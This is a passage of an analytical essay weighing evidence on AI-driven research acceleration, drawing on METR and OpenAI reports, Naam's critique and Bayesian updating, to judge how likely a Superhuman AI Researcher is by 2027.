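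The size of the November revision doesn't show that the group overreacted, because a large jump can be the right response to strong evidence. Twenty-one months of one group's dates are also too short a record for Augenblick and Rabin's test. Mowshowitz's complaint that the group moved too late has some merit. Six weeks before METR published, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, so a forecaster who trusted that estimate could have made part of the move in September. Mowshowitz himself made only minor changes in November because he had made the major ones earlier. It seems to me that the group was responding to real evidence, but did so late and then relied rather heavily on a single number.

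### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, released on 18 November as a sequel to its September report of the same name, supports a slower forecast in some respects. It estimates how often the company's coding agents complete real research tasks without help. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve AI models to users. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better AI might not explain the whole gain.

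OpenAI's researchers said people had supplied all the core ideas they identified for GPT-6 Astra, its September system. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released with the report, some researchers working on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas with an agent. One still considered people better at judging which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last. A Superhuman AI Researcher would need that judgment, and OpenAI's account suggests agents are some way behind people on it.

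They seem closer to the Automated Coder milestone. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest system to having a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. OpenAI also asked staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The milestone is defined by a similar hypothetical choice, in which a company would give up all of its human software engineers to keep its coding agents.

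OpenAI's overall rate of progress appears to have increased much less than Anthropic's. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives OpenAI's growth on an internal version of the capabilities index as 16.4 points a year since August 2025. This is 17% higher than Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year for the frontier since late 2024. METR measured a 90% increase at Anthropic, although the two comparisons use different periods and baselines. AI may help Anthropic's researchers more, or Anthropic may have been catching up with companies ahead of it. The second explanation would also fit METR's lower figure for all developers.

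### Horizons of minutes

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, technology writer Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that the forecasters' trend lines are badly misleading. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is more generous because he raised it to allow for ambiguous or impossible assignments and faulty tools. Estimates that convert capabilities-index scores into METR horizons are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure.

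Forecasters expected some of this gap. METR measures task length by the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and an expert who knows the project can be up to ten times faster. Real work is also messier than benchmark tasks, which a computer has to be able to mark. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly warns that the faster progress it found since 2024 may not extend to tasks where correctness is hard to verify. METR's doubling at Anthropic also applies to well-specified tasks.

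A constant 33-fold gap would only delay the dates by about 20 months, or five doublings at four months each. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because the real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either the benchmark trend or *AI 2027* implied. If he is right, extending the benchmark trend will overstate the real horizon by more each year.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. Treat the two groups of tasks as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a scale of doublings, and draw a curve of METR's type through each month's pair of results:

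| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The same data support a fast trend or a very slow one, depending on the success rate required, because OpenAI's agents became much better at long tasks but hardly more dependable on short ones. The 80% figures are much less secure than the 50% ones because they extend a curve based on only two points far below the shortest tasks in the calculation. The agreement with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because he reached that number only after his adjustments.

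Which row matters more depends on how companies use the agents. A researcher who can spot a failed attempt in a minute can get a lot of value from an agent that succeeds half the time, and can run several at once. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents. A company that wanted to dismiss its researchers would need agents that either fail rarely or detect their own failures. Naam's figures are therefore stronger evidence against SAR in 2027 than against a large speed-up from AI under human supervision.

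### More help, or more money

According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and their analysis leaves open how much came from AI.

Suppose, for example, that a company's index rises 15 points whenever its research inputs triple. Inputs used to triple every year, so the index rose 15 points a year. If inputs now grow ninefold in a year, which is two triplings, the index rises 30 points. The rate of progress has doubled, even though AI may not have made anyone better at research.

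METR's finding about training compute leaves the question open, because a company can also spend more on experiments, data and staff. The two explanations also overlap. By October, the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, up 62% in a month. An economist may count this use of agents as a rise in spending, while METR may count the resulting progress as due to AI.

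The forecast depends on whether spending or AI assistance caused most of the acceleration. A company can't multiply its budget by nine every year for long, so if spending was the main cause, progress should slow when investors lose patience or the supply of chips runs out. If AI was the main cause, better AI could keep producing faster progress, which is how the AI Futures Model gets from coding tools to superintelligence so quickly. METR's 80% is a guess about this, and much of the evidence that could support or undermine it is redacted.

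### Updating on a report that readers can't check

Suppose a reader in October gave a 20% chance that AI had nearly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. A report like METR's then appears, which the reader thinks was 70% likely if the acceleration is real. How much the reader should change the 20% estimate depends on how likely investigators were to report the same thing by mistake if the acceleration isn't real.

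If the reader initially gave a real acceleration a 20% chance, the probability of a correct report is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 and that of a mistaken one is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The reader's new probability of a real acceleration is 0.14/0.30, or 47%. If the chance of a report without a real acceleration were 5% instead of 20%, the second figure would drop to 0.04 and the new probability would be 78%.

Readers lose much of that difference because of redaction. METR's staff saw the evidence and can judge how likely they are to be wrong, but outsiders have to guess. A reader who finds 5% and 20% equally plausible should use the average, 12.5%, and ends up at 58%. Someone who could examine the data and confirm the lower figure would go to 78%, and someone who found a serious flaw would fall back toward 20%. Noise in the benchmarks has a similar effect because it makes a true speed-up of 1.3 more likely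 to look like one of 1.9.

The reader's starting point matters too. A reader who believed the August model's 4% would reach only 13% or 37% after the same report. To reach 80%, that reader would have to think the report almost a hundred times as likely if the acceleration is real as if it isn't. Lifland and colleagues moved that far, so they must have either trusted METR a great deal or never put much faith in their model's 4%. The second seems quite likely, because they regularly adjust the model's results by judgment.

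OpenAI's figures should then lower these estimates. If they were half as likely to appear in a world where AI is nearly doubling the pace of research as in one where it isn't, the reader at 47% should drop to 30%, and the reader at 78% to 64%. The adjustment should be smaller if the question is only about Anthropic, since one company can speed up while another doesn't.

Being confident that the acceleration is real doesn't settle when SAR will arrive. Suppose a reader thinks SAR has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if the acceleration is real and a 10% chance if it isn't. Before the report, the reader gives SAR in 2027 a 20% chance. This rises to 33% if they become 47% confident in the acceleration, and to 49% if they become 78% confident. The reader can therefore accept most of what METR found and still think SAR will probably arrive after 2027. Mowshowitz holds about that position, giving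 2027 somewhat under 50%. He writes in thezvi that he would be surprised but not shocked if nobody slowed down and nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028. He leaves room for this because past observations are noisy, and small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can shift its dates a lot.

McCandlish said in November that Anthropic planned to publish, within weeks, its own analysis of its progress. Data that outsiders can examine could help readers judge the chance of a mistake better than METR's conclusions did. But readers should barely change their views if the analysis reaches the same conclusion from the same hidden evidence.
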